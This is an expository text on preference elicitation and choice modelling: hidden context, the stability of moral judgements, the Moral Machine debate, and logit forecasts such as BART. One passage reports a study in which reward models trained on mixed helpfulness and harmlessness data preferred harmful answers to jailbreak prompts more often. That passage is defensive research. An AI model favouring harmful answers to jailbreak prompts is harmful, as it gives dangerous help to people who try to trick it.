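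The rankings from different contexts were similar overall, with an average correlation of 0.96, but 60.8% of outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least two contexts. The rates at which the models traded one outcome against another also changed. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate in any context was 2.47 times the lowest. That ratio needs to be compared with a shuffled baseline, because the highest of five noisy estimates would exceed the lowest even if context had no effect.

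The correlation was high because the models kept broad categories of outcomes in much the same order, and the changes in ranking were mostly among similar outcomes. Someone testing the kidney model should therefore compare the rankings among similar patients as well as the overall ranking, and also the rate at which people trade years against dependents.

The bare question was also a poor baseline, because a survey without special instructions still creates a context. Rankings from the bare question differed from the rest more than those of any other context except Reddit.

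Trhlik and colleagues also checked whether trivial changes would have the same effect. In a related experiment, language models compared countries on traits such as culture and democracy. For one model, changing the context significantly altered the choices in 22 of 60 tests. Rewording the question did so in 3 of 30 tests, and changing the randomness of the model's answers did so in 8 of 150, about as many as chance would produce.

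These results show what the test can detect, but they are not evidence about people. A language model learns from text by a great many authors, and when it writes a Reddit post it may be imitating what Reddit users say. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user expects. People's choices could be more or less stable than the model's.

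### When nobody recorded the context

A researcher with an old data set may have no context labels to compare. For this situation, Siththaranjan and colleagues developed distributional preference learning, which fits a distribution of utilities for each option instead of a single value. In the simpler of their two versions, each option has a mean utility μ and a standard deviation σ, and the choice probability is

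P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If some people love an option and others hate it, its choice probabilities stay closer to one half than its mean would suggest, and the fit gives it a large σ.

The fitted distributions also provide a measure of explained variance:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within options)

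Suppose three patients have mean utilities of 1, 2 and 3, so the variance between them is 0.67, and the variance within each patient's distribution is 0.33. Then r² is 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.33) = 0.67. An r² of 1 would mean that the recorded features account for all the variation in utility, and a lower r² would mean that hidden context accounts for more of it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tried the method on a public data set of chatbot answers from the AI company Anthropic. In half of the comparisons, the judges had picked the more helpful and honest answer, and in the other half the less harmful one. The models did not receive this information. The second version of the method, in the right-hand column, spreads each answer's probability over ten fixed levels of utility:

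| Data | r², mean and standard deviation | r², ten levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both together | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was clearly lower for the combined data, which revealed the mixture. But a researcher who had only the mixed data would not know whether an r² of 0.53 was unusually low, because 0.53 was the score of the mixed data in one version and of the harmlessness data alone in the other.

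Mixing the data made an ordinary reward model prefer harmful answers more often. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected 187 pairs of answers to "jailbreak" prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. The model preferred the harmful answer in 4% of pairs when fitted to the harmlessness data alone and in 25% when fitted to the combined data. The ten-level version reduced this to 13% when the researchers scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution, which penalises answers on which the two objectives conflict. Its accuracy at judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

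Preparing this experiment revealed a weakness of the method. In the original data, most prompts in the helpfulness half were innocent, while most in the harmlessness half were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so a model could infer the objective from the prompt. To hide the objective properly, Siththaranjan and colleagues had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data according to the opposite objective.

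In most data sets nobody takes this step, and a context that varies with a recorded feature can go unnoticed. Suppose that British respondents judged only children and Japanese respondents judged only adults. A model that includes the patients' ages could fit both groups well and have a high r² by treating a difference between countries as a difference between ages. The mistake would show up only when British respondents judged adults. The method also can't find a context that never varied. If everyone answered online, the data contain no information about how the same people would choose at a patient's bedside.

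### Asking the same person twice

A low r² doesn't show what kind of hidden context is affecting the choices. If respondents split 50–50 over two patients, everyone may be guessing, half may firmly prefer one patient and half the other, or nobody may have a preference and the survey forced them to pick. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous answers to such a question can't distinguish these cases, no matter how many people answer.

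Two changes to the survey can help test whether unrecorded circumstances drive the choices. The first is to let respondents decline to choose. The share who decline shows how common indifference is. The second is to ask some respondents the same question twice. The researcher can then compare the rate at which two people give different answers with the rate at which one person does. Saravanan and colleagues prove that the gap between these rates measures lasting disagreement between people.

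In the original kidney example, 60% of respondents chose A over B, so two random respondents disagree 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of the time. If individuals also change their own answers 48% of the time when asked again, the split is pure noise. If they never do, it comes entirely from lasting differences between respondents. If they change their answers 20% of the time, lasting differences account for the other 28 percentage points. The researcher can use this comparison to see how much the 60% depends on who took the survey.

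The calculation assumes that a person's two answers are related only through their lasting preference. People who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are, while a long gap between answers gives them time to change their minds. Saravanan and colleagues tested their method only on simulated data.

Asking each person about different pairs also helps. Halpern and colleagues review proofs about populations whose utilities are weighted sums of features. If each person makes only one comparison, a population in which nobody cares can look the same as one evenly split between strong opposing views. A researcher with two comparisons per person can recover the mix of types under certain conditions. A survey should therefore keep a code that links each person's answers, even if it records nothing else about that person.

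### Fitting several sets of values at once

Distributional preference learning describes each option separately, so it doesn't show whether the people who value one option highly also value another highly. Suppose half the public gives patient A a utility of 2 and patient B a utility of 0, and the other half does the reverse. Each patient's distribution is then half 2s and half 0s. The distributions would be the same if half the public gave both patients 2 and the other half gave both 0. If a hospital treats both patients, everyone gets a total utility of 2 in the first case, but in the second case half the public gets 4 and the other half gets 0.

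Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, make this criticism about tasks with several steps, and accept that it matters less when a system makes one isolated choice. Their alternative looks for a set of reward functions that together suit all the groups, without knowing which group gave which answers. It starts with random candidates and goes through the recorded choices in random order, dropping every candidate that predicts the current choice wrongly, unless that would leave none. The survivor goes into the next round. Each selection uses a new order, so different groups' choices get priority at different times, and candidates that suit a minority can survive. The method then makes small random changes to the survivors and repeats the process.

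Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that the set the method searches for contains the best solution for each group, but their proof assumes that nobody makes mistakes. With real answers, a careless click can look like the considered view of a small group.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies whether one model can infer a new person's reward function from a few of that person's choices. For the kidney model, this would mean asking each new committee member several questions before predicting the rest of their decisions, so the forecast would depend less on the old mix of respondents. The method assumes that everyone's utility is a weighted sum of the same known features. If a committee member cares how long a patient has been waiting, but the model has no feature for waiting time, a few answers about years and dependents will not reveal that preference.

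## Whether moral choices hold across days, situations and real stakes

A hospital that adopts weights from an online survey assumes that respondents would have given much the same answers on another day, and that those answers are a guide to what people would choose when someone's life depends on the decision. Psychologists and economists have tested both assumptions and found that moral choices are fairly stable from week to week, but are a much weaker guide to what the same person will do in a different kind of situation.

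### Asking about the same patients again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) tested how stable people's answers are by asking them repeatedly about fictional kidney patients. They asked 30 people in one study and 82 in another to complete ten online sessions over two weeks, each with 60 pairs of patients. In the second study, the patients differed in years of life gained, elderly dependents, time on the waiting list, expected working hours and obesity. Six pairs appeared in every session, with the patients and features reordered to make the pairs harder to recognise. Three of the six had an obvious answer, and the other three were meant to divide people.

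Stability here is the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. It ranges from 50% to 100%, the score of someone who never changes their answer. In the second study, average stability was about 99% for each of the obvious pairs and between 86% and 88% for the contested ones. Some people scored only 50% on a contested pair, and only five of the 52 people in the analysis never changed an answer to any of the six. In the first study, the contested pairs scored between 90% and 95%, but only one of them divided people as intended.

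These figures cover only the 19 and 52 people who answered at least half of the questions. Those who dropped out may have been less careful, so stability among the general public could be lower.

People still agreed with themselves much more than with each other. On the most evenly split pair, participants chose one patient 53% of the time, so two answers from different people would disagree about half the time. We estimate that two answers from the same person would disagree about 20% of the time, based on the average stability on that pair and its spread across participants. Lasting differences between people therefore account for roughly 30 of the 50 percentage points of disagreement.

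### Noise or changing weights

Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changed answers. In the second study, people had to confirm each choice, and they went back to correct it in fewer than 2% of cases. On the contested pairs, they also took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice, with a median of 8 seconds instead of 6. How close the two patients were in utility explained more. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a Bradley–Terry model to each person's choices and found that people were more stable on contested pairs when the model gave the two patients very different utilities.

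The logit formula predicts that a person's answers to close questions will vary even if their weights never change. If one patient's utility is higher by 4.6, the formula predicts that the person will choose that patient 99% of the time. If it is higher by 1.8, the prediction falls to 86%.

Boerstler and colleagues think that people's decision rules also changed. They fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. In the second study, predictions from two sessions with the same person matched for 80% of pairs on average, compared with 73% for different people. Some mismatch is unavoidable because 60 answers are too few to determine a model exactly. To measure how much, the researchers simulated people who followed a strict rule, such as looking at waiting time first and at dependents only to break a tie. Predictions from different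 sessions of these simulated people matched for 89% of pairs.

The gap between 80% and 89% is weaker evidence than it looks. The simulated people never wavered over close calls, but a real person with fixed weights and some noise would, which alone would lower the agreement between fitted models. A fairer baseline would simulate people with fixed weights who reverse close calls as often as the participants did. Researchers can also repeat a pair within each session, as Boerstler and colleagues did in the second study. Two answers from the same session should match more often than two from different days if people's weights drift from day to day, but about equally often if the changes are just noise, unless people remember their earlier answer.

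A model fitted to one session would have made a different prediction for about one pair in five if the same person had taken the survey on another day. Spreading the questions over several days reduces this problem, but dropping the difficult ones doesn't, because respondents with very different weights give the same answer to an obvious pair. Boerstler and colleagues point out that close calls produce both the least stable answers and the most informative ones.

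Instability in individual answers matters less when estimating only the share of the public that favours each patient, because independent changes mostly cancel out. In Snowberg's year-long survey, the distribution of economic choices hardly changed even though individuals changed their answers. Boerstler and colleagues measured stability only in individuals, so it is still an assumption that the shares of moral choices are equally steady.

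### Changes of mind without reasons

A person might also change an answer because they have thought about it more. The hospital would then have a reason to prefer the later answer. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, looked for signs of this. They asked 288 people, mostly in Britain, to rate six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. The scale had seven points, from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". Six to eight days later, the same people rated the same dilemmas again, with the characters' names changed.

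The two sets of ratings had an average correlation of 0.66. On a typical dilemma, about half of the participants gave a different rating the second time, and 14% moved from one side of the scale to the other. The share who switched sides ranged from 8% to 20% across dilemmas. Those who switched moved by 3.6 points on average, so most of the switches were more than small shifts around the midpoint.

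In a third round a week later, 241 of these people rated the dilemmas again and answered questions about their reasoning. Those who had already switched sides were more likely than others to switch again. This counts against reflection as the cause of the earlier changes, because judgements changed by reflection should have lasted. Only 16% said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind, and these people accounted for about a fifth of the switches. People who scored higher on tests of open-minded or reflective thinking were not clearly more likely to change their judgements.

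So there is usually no reason to treat the second week's answer as wiser than the first. Classifying people by a single question is also risky. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong note that a researcher who used one dilemma to label people as utilitarian or not would label about one in seven differently a week later. Dilemmas about sacrifice don't seem unusually unstable, since retests of other moral questionnaires have produced correlations between 0.44 and 0.82.

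### The same dilemma in other countries

Bago and colleagues ran a replication in 45 countries, covering every inhabited continent, to test whether people find it more acceptable to redirect a runaway trolley than to push someone into its path. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a paper about models of such judgements, reports that people did in all 45.

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, collected 70,000 responses to these two dilemmas and a third one. They found the same qualitative pattern in every country, but its strength varied considerably. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* reports, in summarising these results, that the three dilemmas' order of acceptability was the same in every country, but people in Eastern countries were less willing to accept a sacrifice than people in Western ones. The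 45-country replication had broadly similar results.

For a choice model, this means that the penalty for pushing someone has the same sign in every country studied, but the general willingness to sacrifice one person for several differs between countries. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 80% of people in one country accept redirecting the trolley and 50% accept pushing. The penalty for pushing is then 1.39 units of utility. In a country where only 60% accept redirecting, a researcher could keep this penalty, re-estimate the general willingness from the 60%, and predict that 27% will accept pushing. The replications support the prediction that the share will be below 60%, but they give much less support to the 27%, which also depends on the size of the penalty.

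### When people can ask for equal treatment

Even a huge sample from many countries can share a single unusual feature. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) used a website about self-driving cars to collect decisions in ten languages from people in 233 countries and territories. Every one of these people had to choose which group the car would kill.

Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, objected that a forced choice can make people appear to want discrimination that they reject. They asked participants in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should be programmed. Half had to favour one group, and their answers closely matched the Moral Machine results. The other half could also choose equal treatment of both groups. When choosing between men and women, 87.7% of people saved women if forced to pick, but 97.9%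 chose equal treatment when it was available. People also preferred equal treatment on age, fitness and social status, but they still wanted the car to save more people over fewer.

This result doesn't require any change in what people think about men and women. It doesn't violate IIA either, because the odds between saving women and saving men could have stayed the same among the few who still chose between them. But a model fitted to forced choices has no information about the utility of equal treatment, so it could predict every forced choice and still lead a manufacturer to adopt a policy that nearly everyone rejects.

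In their reply, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues made two main points, the first about wording. Bigman and Gray's first two options mentioned killing, as in "kill children and save elderly people", while the third referred only to treating lives equally. In a later study, Bigman and Gray changed the third option to say that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. The share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% wanted the car to favour people who obeyed the law.

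The second point came from unpublished Moral Machine data. After their 13 decisions, visitors could set a slider for each consideration, with the middle meaning equal treatment. More than 585,000 people adjusted at least one. They kept strong preferences for saving humans over animals, larger groups, younger people and pedestrians who were crossing legally. Equal treatment was the most common setting for gender and fitness, where the forced choices had also shown only weak preferences. The only clear reversal was on social status, where people tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas but asked for equal treatment on the sliders.

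Each slider, however, started at an estimate of the person's preference based on the choices they had just made, which would tend to keep the two sets of answers close together. Age remains in dispute, since about 80% of Bigman and Gray's first sample wanted the car to treat children and elderly people equally, while most slider users favoured the young. Awad and colleagues accept that the two methods may be measuring different parts of preferences that people have not yet made consistent. A hospital writing a general rule has reason to ask people about the rule as well as about pairs of patients, because they may reject the rule that their own choices imply.

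Equal treatment also doesn't determine what the car should do. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that people mainly want the car to ignore personal characteristics, and that this has to be combined with a further rule. Suppose the car is heading for a woman and could swerve into a man. A car that ignores gender could choose at random, giving each an even chance, or stay on course and kill the woman. Paulo and colleagues offered people random choice, alternation and staying on course as impartial options, and staying on course was the most popular.

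A utility that depends only on who survives can't represent a strict preference for choosing at random. A coin toss scores the average of the two outcomes, so it can never score higher than the better one. If saving the woman scores 1.0 and saving the man scores 0.5, the toss scores 0.75, which is less than saving the woman. To represent someone who prefers the toss, the model needs a feature that describes how the car decides.

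### A shock for one mouse or five

Answers to an online survey have no real consequences, so they could differ from what people would do in a real emergency. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, tested this by staging a dilemma. Each of 192 students saw one mouse in one cage and five in another, both connected to an electroshock machine. An experimenter explained that in 20 seconds the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students only read about the situation and said what they would do.

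In the hypothetical version, 66% said they would press the button, but 84% pressed it in the real one. The students had also rated ten conventional dilemmas. Those who more strongly favoured sacrificing one to save several were more likely to say they would press the button in the hypothetical version (odds ratio 2.14, where 1 means no association). In the real version, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was too close to 1 to be statistically significant. But students who had favoured sacrifice pressed the real button faster and felt less doubt and discomfort about their decision. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour.

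Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant association and a non-significant one may not differ significantly from each other. When they compared the two directly, the difference could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.32). The study had only a 46% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study could not settle the question, though they thought the data slightly favoured a weaker association in the real dilemma.

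Plunkett and Greene (2019) combined each student's ratings of the two sides of the conventional dilemmas into a single score. This score had a borderline significant odds ratio of 1.56 for the real choice. Bostyn and Roets objected that the score treats two separate attitudes as opposite ends of one scale. Plunkett and Greene also argued that trolley dilemmas are most useful for showing how different mental processes compete within a person, and that they can do this even if they predict no differences between people.

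The two groups also differed in timing. The real choice came one or two weeks after the conventional dilemmas, while the students in the hypothetical group apparently answered everything in one sitting. People's ratings change so much in a week that the association would probably weaken somewhat even if real stakes made no difference.

The difference between 66% and 84% has better support, but it doesn't provide a general correction for hypothetical answers. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, describe an earlier experiment in which people could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by taking a meal from one other child:

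| Decision | Would intervene (hypothetical) | Intervened (real) |
|---|---|---|
| Shock to mice, Belgian students | 66% | 84% |
| Children's meals, British participants | 91% | 80% |
| Children's meals, Chinese participants | 73% | 49% |

Using the mouse study to adjust the answers about meals would have made the forecast worse. Colman and colleagues suggest that people may redistribute pain differently from other kinds of harm. They also question whether the students believed the shocks were real. Students later told Bostyn and colleagues that they had been, on average, 55% sure that no shock would come. But only 12 had been completely certain, and leaving out the sceptics didn't change the results.

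Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defended hypothetical dilemmas on different grounds. They argued that few people will ever have to make such a decision, but everyone judges those who do. Respondents to the kidney survey, likewise, will never allocate a kidney themselves. The hospital needs evidence about decisions with real consequences if it wants to predict what a transplant committee will do. But if it wants to know which allocations the public would approve of, it needs people's judgements of others' decisions, which a survey can collect directly.

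### Real shocks to people

A larger study, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, replaced the mice with people and gave real shocks. Across two experiments, 794 participants each met three volunteers who were working with the researchers. Two of the volunteers would receive a painful but safe shock unless the participant chose to have the third shocked instead. Bostyn explains in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* that to do this, the participant had to go over to the third volunteer, make eye contact and push a button on that volunteer's shoulder.

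This time, participants' answers to traditional dilemmas two weeks earlier did predict their behaviour. The paper describes the prediction as moderate, while Bostyn's essay calls it "very modest". Either way, the result counts against the strong reading of the mouse study, that hypothetical answers are uninformative about real choices. Neither the volunteers' gender nor how close participants stood to them significantly affected participants' choices.

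The participants then watched the shocks and faced the same choice again. About a third of them switched, mainly to spread the pain more evenly. One participant told the researchers that the switch was a deliberate reversal of their first choice. According to Bostyn, a participant's first decision gave no information about the second.

A switching rate of one third does not by itself show that the first round influenced the second. If 80% of people redirected the shock in each round and the two decisions were unrelated, 32% would switch by chance. But participants' answers from two weeks earlier predicted what they did, so they differed from one another in lasting ways. If the first round had no influence, a person's first real choice should have predicted their second as well. More likely, a wish to share the harm cancelled out the consistency people would otherwise have shown, which also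 fits the reasons they gave.

### Utility with a memory

A choice model whose only feature is the number of people shocked can't represent this wish. The second round offers the same options as the first, so the model gives them the same utilities and probabilities. Suppose each shock subtracts 1 from an option's utility. Redirecting then has a utility of −1 and doing nothing has a utility of −2, so the model predicts that 73% of people will redirect in either round.

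Now suppose a shock subtracts a further 1 if the person receiving it has already had one. The predictions then depend on what happened before:

| Situation | Utility of redirecting | Utility of doing nothing | Share predicted to redirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | −1 | −2 | 73% |
| Second round, after a shock to the single person | −2 | −2 | 50% |
| Second round, after shocks to the pair | −1 | −4 | 95% |

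These numbers are invented, but they show that the model needs only an added feature for each person's history to represent sharing harm over time. It is still an ordinary logit model with fixed weights. Alternatively, the analyst could treat each whole sequence of shocks as one option with its own utility. In both cases, the data must include decisions with different histories, because first-round choices contain no information about the weight on history.

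Boerstler and colleagues' second study included the patient's years on the waiting list, but a hospital's own past decisions could matter too. If the hospital gives every kidney to the patient with the highest utility, patients with few years to gain may lose every time, even when 40% of the public would have chosen them in each separate case. Respondents who favour the patient with more years to gain in a single comparison might object to the hundredth such decision in a row. A survey of isolated pairs can't detect that objection, even if respondents' answers are stable.

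### Which dispositions carry over

People may also apply different principles to different kinds of dilemma. In *Ends versus Means*, Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024) studied this with 593 participants, mostly students, who each made choices in 12 tasks. Six tasks set a good result against an objectionable way of getting it. One of these was a trolley problem with real consequences, in which participants could save three statistical lives by actively sacrificing one.

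Four of the other tasks started from an easy choice between giving 15 euros to a charity for children with cancer and giving 2 euros to another participant. When that was the whole choice, 93% chose the charity. Bénabou and colleagues then added a moral reason not to choose it. In three versions, a participant had to lie to someone, bribe someone or make an anonymous statement that most people would find repugnant to get the larger donation. In the fourth, other people's choices had already made the donation impossible, so voting for it was purely a gesture and cost another participant money. The sixth task was whether to follow a pointless rule that nobody enforced.

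Between 20% and 44% of participants, depending on the task, put the principle ahead of the result. Misunderstanding probably doesn't explain this, because when the researchers changed the payoffs so that one option satisfied both principle and result, between 88% and 96% of a separate group chose it.

About 25% of participants refused to sacrifice the one person in the trolley choice, whether the lives were real or hypothetical. This lack of effect contrasts with the mouse study, perhaps because the mice were in the room, while a statistical life is abstract even when it is real.

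The trolley choice also predicted almost nothing else. It had a correlation of 0.16 with behaviour in the lying game and less than 0.06 with behaviour in each of the other ten games. The remaining choices between ends and means were largely unrelated to one another as well. We can see this by comparing how many times participants put principle first with what would happen if all six choices were independent. The right-hand column assumes a probability of 32% for each choice, the midpoint between 20% and 44%:

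| Times a person put principle first | Participants | Expected if choices were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Never | about 10% | 10% |
| Once | about 27% | 28% |
| Two or three times | about 50% | 53% |
| Four or more times | about 10% | 9% |

If the participants had been a mixture of committed rule-followers and committed utilitarians, many more of them would have been in the first and last rows.

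Unreliable answers can't explain such low correlations. Noise makes two choices look less related than they are, and the standard correction divides their correlation by the square root of the product of their reliabilities. If both choices were as reliable as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's ratings, at 0.66, the correlation of 0.16 would rise to 0.24 and a correlation of 0.06 to only 0.09. Even if both reliabilities were 0.4, the 0.06 would rise to 0.15.

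Generosity was more consistent. A week later, the same participants played six games in which they could benefit themselves or others. In one of these, the dictator game, a participant decides how much money to give away. The amount people gave correlated with their behaviour in all five other games, at between 0.2 and 0.65. The lower end is weak, since a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation between people, compared with 42% for 0.65. Nearly all the games involve dividing money, which may explain part of the consistency. The choices between ends and means showed no comparable pattern, but they were also no more alike in their effects on the chooser's own payoff than the games were in their rules.

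People's generosity was unrelated to how they chose between ends and means, so a researcher can't treat "being moral" as a single trait and estimate it from whichever choices are easiest to collect. A weight on other people's welfare estimated in one giving game has a reasonable chance of being useful in another, but a general weight on avoiding objectionable means is unlikely to be useful across situations. People who refuse to lie for a good cause are not reliably the same people who refuse to bribe for one.

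The kidney survey measures how people compare patients who have done nothing to influence the decision. Suppose the hospital also wants to know what respondents think of a doctor who exaggerates a patient's symptoms to get that patient a kidney sooner. The survey's weights on years of life and dependents could describe how much good the kidney would do, but they don't capture any objection to lying. The hospital would have to ask about the doctor directly, because answers about trolleys would be a poor substitute.

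## How choice models have done at forecasting real behaviour

The hospital may never find out whether its kidney model predicts the public's choices correctly. Transport planners can check their forecasts by counting passengers after a new railway opens, and economists can do something similar when a government introduces a new policy. These cases are the most direct evidence on whether a choice model's weights work outside the range of the data it was fitted to, though the best-known case is less impressive than its reputation suggests.

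### The Bay Area forecast

In 1972, while San Francisco's Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART) was under construction, Daniel McFadden's team surveyed local commuters about how they travelled to work. The team fitted a logit model to the answers and used its weights to predict travel in 1975, when BART was running.

McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls that the official forecast gave BART about 15% of all work trips. Planners had based it loosely on a gravity model, which treats traffic between two districts like the attraction between two planets. More people or jobs increase the traffic, and a longer journey reduces it. The logit model predicted 6.3%, and the actual share was 6.2%. McFadden (2001), in *Decisiones económicas*, the Spanish text of his Nobel lecture, gives the same results with their standard errors:

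| Way to work | Predicted | Standard error (percentage points) | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car alone | 55.8% | 11.4 | 59.9% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 10.7 | 21.7% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 3.7 | 12.2% |
| BART | 6.3% | 2.5 | 6.2% |

McFadden admits the team was lucky to come so close. The forecast had a standard error of 2.5 points, so even a model of exactly the right form would come within 0.2 points of the actual share only about one time in 16. An actual share of 3% or 10% would also have been compatible with the forecast.

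The model was much less accurate about who would ride. It predicted 40 BART riders among 631 people, and 39 rode. But the probabilities it gave those 39 people add up to only 11 riders, and the other 29 came from small probabilities spread over people who travelled some other way. Errors like these cancel in any good probability forecast, so they don't count against the 6.3% forecast. The model did partly distinguish riders from non-riders, giving actual riders an average probability of 29% and everyone else 5%.

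### The commuters missing from the table

Kenneth Train, a member of McFadden's team, published a fuller account of the test. Train (1977), in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test*, describes a logit model with 22 weights, fitted to 771 workers. Before BART, they could drive alone, share a car, walk to a bus or drive to a bus. To forecast travel in 1975, Train added three options, which were to reach BART on foot, by bus or by car:

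| Way to work | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Car alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9% | 5.2% |
| All BART | 12.3% | 6.8% |

The model predicted that about 48 people in the sample would walk to BART, but only four did. Train then dropped those four people from the data, removed walking to BART from everyone's options, and recalculated the shares. The new BART shares add up to 6.3% predicted and 6.2% actual. These totals, the other shares and the number of people (631) all match McFadden's table.

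A planner using this full model before BART opened would therefore have forecast 12.3%, which is closer to the official 15% than to the actual 6.8%. The famous 6.3% came from removing the option afterwards. That was a sensible way to test the rest of the model, and Train explained clearly what he had done, but nobody could have known in 1972 that this was the option to remove.

McFadden doesn't mention the removal where he presents the table, but he does say that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated people's willingness to walk to public transport and their use of buses once BART was available. Henderson, the editor of *The Concise Encyclopedia of Economics*, leaves out these qualifications when he tells the story, and gives only the 15%, the 6.3% and the 6.2%.

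Even a correct total would have been a poor guide to some decisions. The full forecast was that 61% of BART's riders would arrive on foot, but only 9% did. A planner who trusted the 61% figure would have built far too little parking, even if other errors had brought the total down to 6.8%. Errors also offset one another in McFadden's table, where the forecasts for buses and carpools are too high and the forecast for driving alone is too low.

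### Which weights failed

The logit model overpredicted public transport use by 37%, and Train considered three possible causes. The first was the model's assumption of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which leads it to predict too much public transport if people see buses and BART as close substitutes. Train tried two models in which people first choose between driving, carpooling and public transport, and then choose a particular kind of public transport. These still overpredicted public transport use by 35% and 22%, so the logit assumption was at most part of the problem.

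He then used data from after the opening to test whether commuters weighed BART's features differently from a bus's. They might mind a minute on a comfortable train less than a minute on a bus, for example, or mind walking through a station car park more than walking along a pavement. He found no significant differences between BART and the bus in the weights on riding, walking, changing vehicles or waiting for the first one.

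The error was in a constant, a fixed number that travel models usually add to each option's utility to represent everything about the option that the recorded features leave out. Nobody can estimate this constant for an option that doesn't exist yet, so the team had assumed that walking to BART had the same constant as walking to a bus. When Train fitted the model to the later data, the constant for walking to BART was significantly lower. If we treat all commuters as identical, the constant would have to be about 2.5 lower for the forecast to match the actual share. In this model, that is equivalent to 37 extra minutes of walking per round trip. Train could tell that something was missing from the model but couldn't identify it.

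The third problem was an error in the data on walking times. The researchers had built their description of the 1975 bus network from a plan for 1980 by deleting the lines that didn't exist yet, but they forgot to lengthen the walks to the remaining lines. The average walk to a bus was 1.78 times as long in the earlier data, although the network had barely changed. This error probably explains why the model still overpredicted bus travel after Train removed the walkers. He called his conclusions tentative because the team was still recalculating the walking times by hand.

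### Asking about options that don't exist yet

A survey can provide some information about a missing constant. Researchers describe a future train and ask people to choose between it and their current way of travelling, varying the times and fares from question to question. McFadden thinks well-designed questions of this kind have much improved forecasts for new products.

The answers are biased in their own way, because someone who says yes to a new train doesn't have to buy a ticket or get up earlier to catch it. Suppose 20% of respondents say they would take a planned ferry, and 10% take it when it opens. Lowering the ferry's constant by 0.81 corrects the total. But the analyst learns the size of the correction only after the opening, and using it for a second ferry assumes that people will exaggerate by the same amount. The hypothetical moral dilemmas discussed earlier give reason to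 doubt this, since people intervened more often than they had predicted in one experiment and less often in another.

A single correction also fails if the bias affects the weights. People who aren't spending their own money may give too little weight to fares, and the survey will then overstate the demand for expensive services. The safest approach is to combine the two kinds of data, using stated choices for features that nobody has experienced and actual choices for everything else.

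### A new metro line in Amsterdam

Amsterdam opened a north–south metro line in July 2018 and rearranged its buses and trams around it. *Validation of a multi-modal transit route choice model using smartcard data* (Dixit, Cats and colleagues, 2023) fitted a logit model to 382,295 morning journeys from before the opening and used it to predict 563,210 journeys from after it. The two datasets were about three months apart.

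Most of the weights changed between the two periods, but the old model predicted the new journeys about as well as a model fitted to them. It closely predicted individual choices and the shares of bus, tram and metro, but made larger errors for particular routes and stretches of line.

The amount of data probably explains part of why a model with the wrong weights could predict so well, since with hundreds of thousands of journeys even a trivial difference in a weight is statistically significant. The differences may also have offset one another, just as several pairs of weights in the kidney example gave patient A the same 60% against B. For example, if a city's slow routes all need an extra change, a model with too little weight on time and too much on changes can predict well until the city opens a slow route that doesn't need one.

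The test was easier than the BART forecast in two ways. Amsterdam already had metro lines, so Dixit and colleagues could estimate a constant for the metro before the new line opened. They also took the list of available routes from the journeys people made after the opening. A planner forecasting before the opening would have had to guess that list.

Dixit and colleagues also found that the predictions became much worse when they replaced the separate weights for bus, tram and metro with common ones. Accounting for overlap between routes improved the fit to the old journeys but didn't clearly improve the predictions of new ones. They cite James Fox, who similarly found that letting people differ in how they weigh time and money improved the fit to the original data but did not necessarily make the model more transferable.

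### Why a new policy can break an old pattern

The Amsterdam passengers had new routes to choose from, but the rules of travel stayed the same. New rules can also change what people expect. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that a formula fitted under one policy may stop working under another, because people adjust to the new policy.

Suppose a company offers a bonus to anyone over 55 who retires this year, and many people accept. An analyst derives a formula in which bonuses increase retirement. The company then starts offering the bonus every third year. Workers soon learn to wait for the next one, and few retire in the years between. They may value money and free time as they did before, but the analyst's formula no longer predicts when they will leave.

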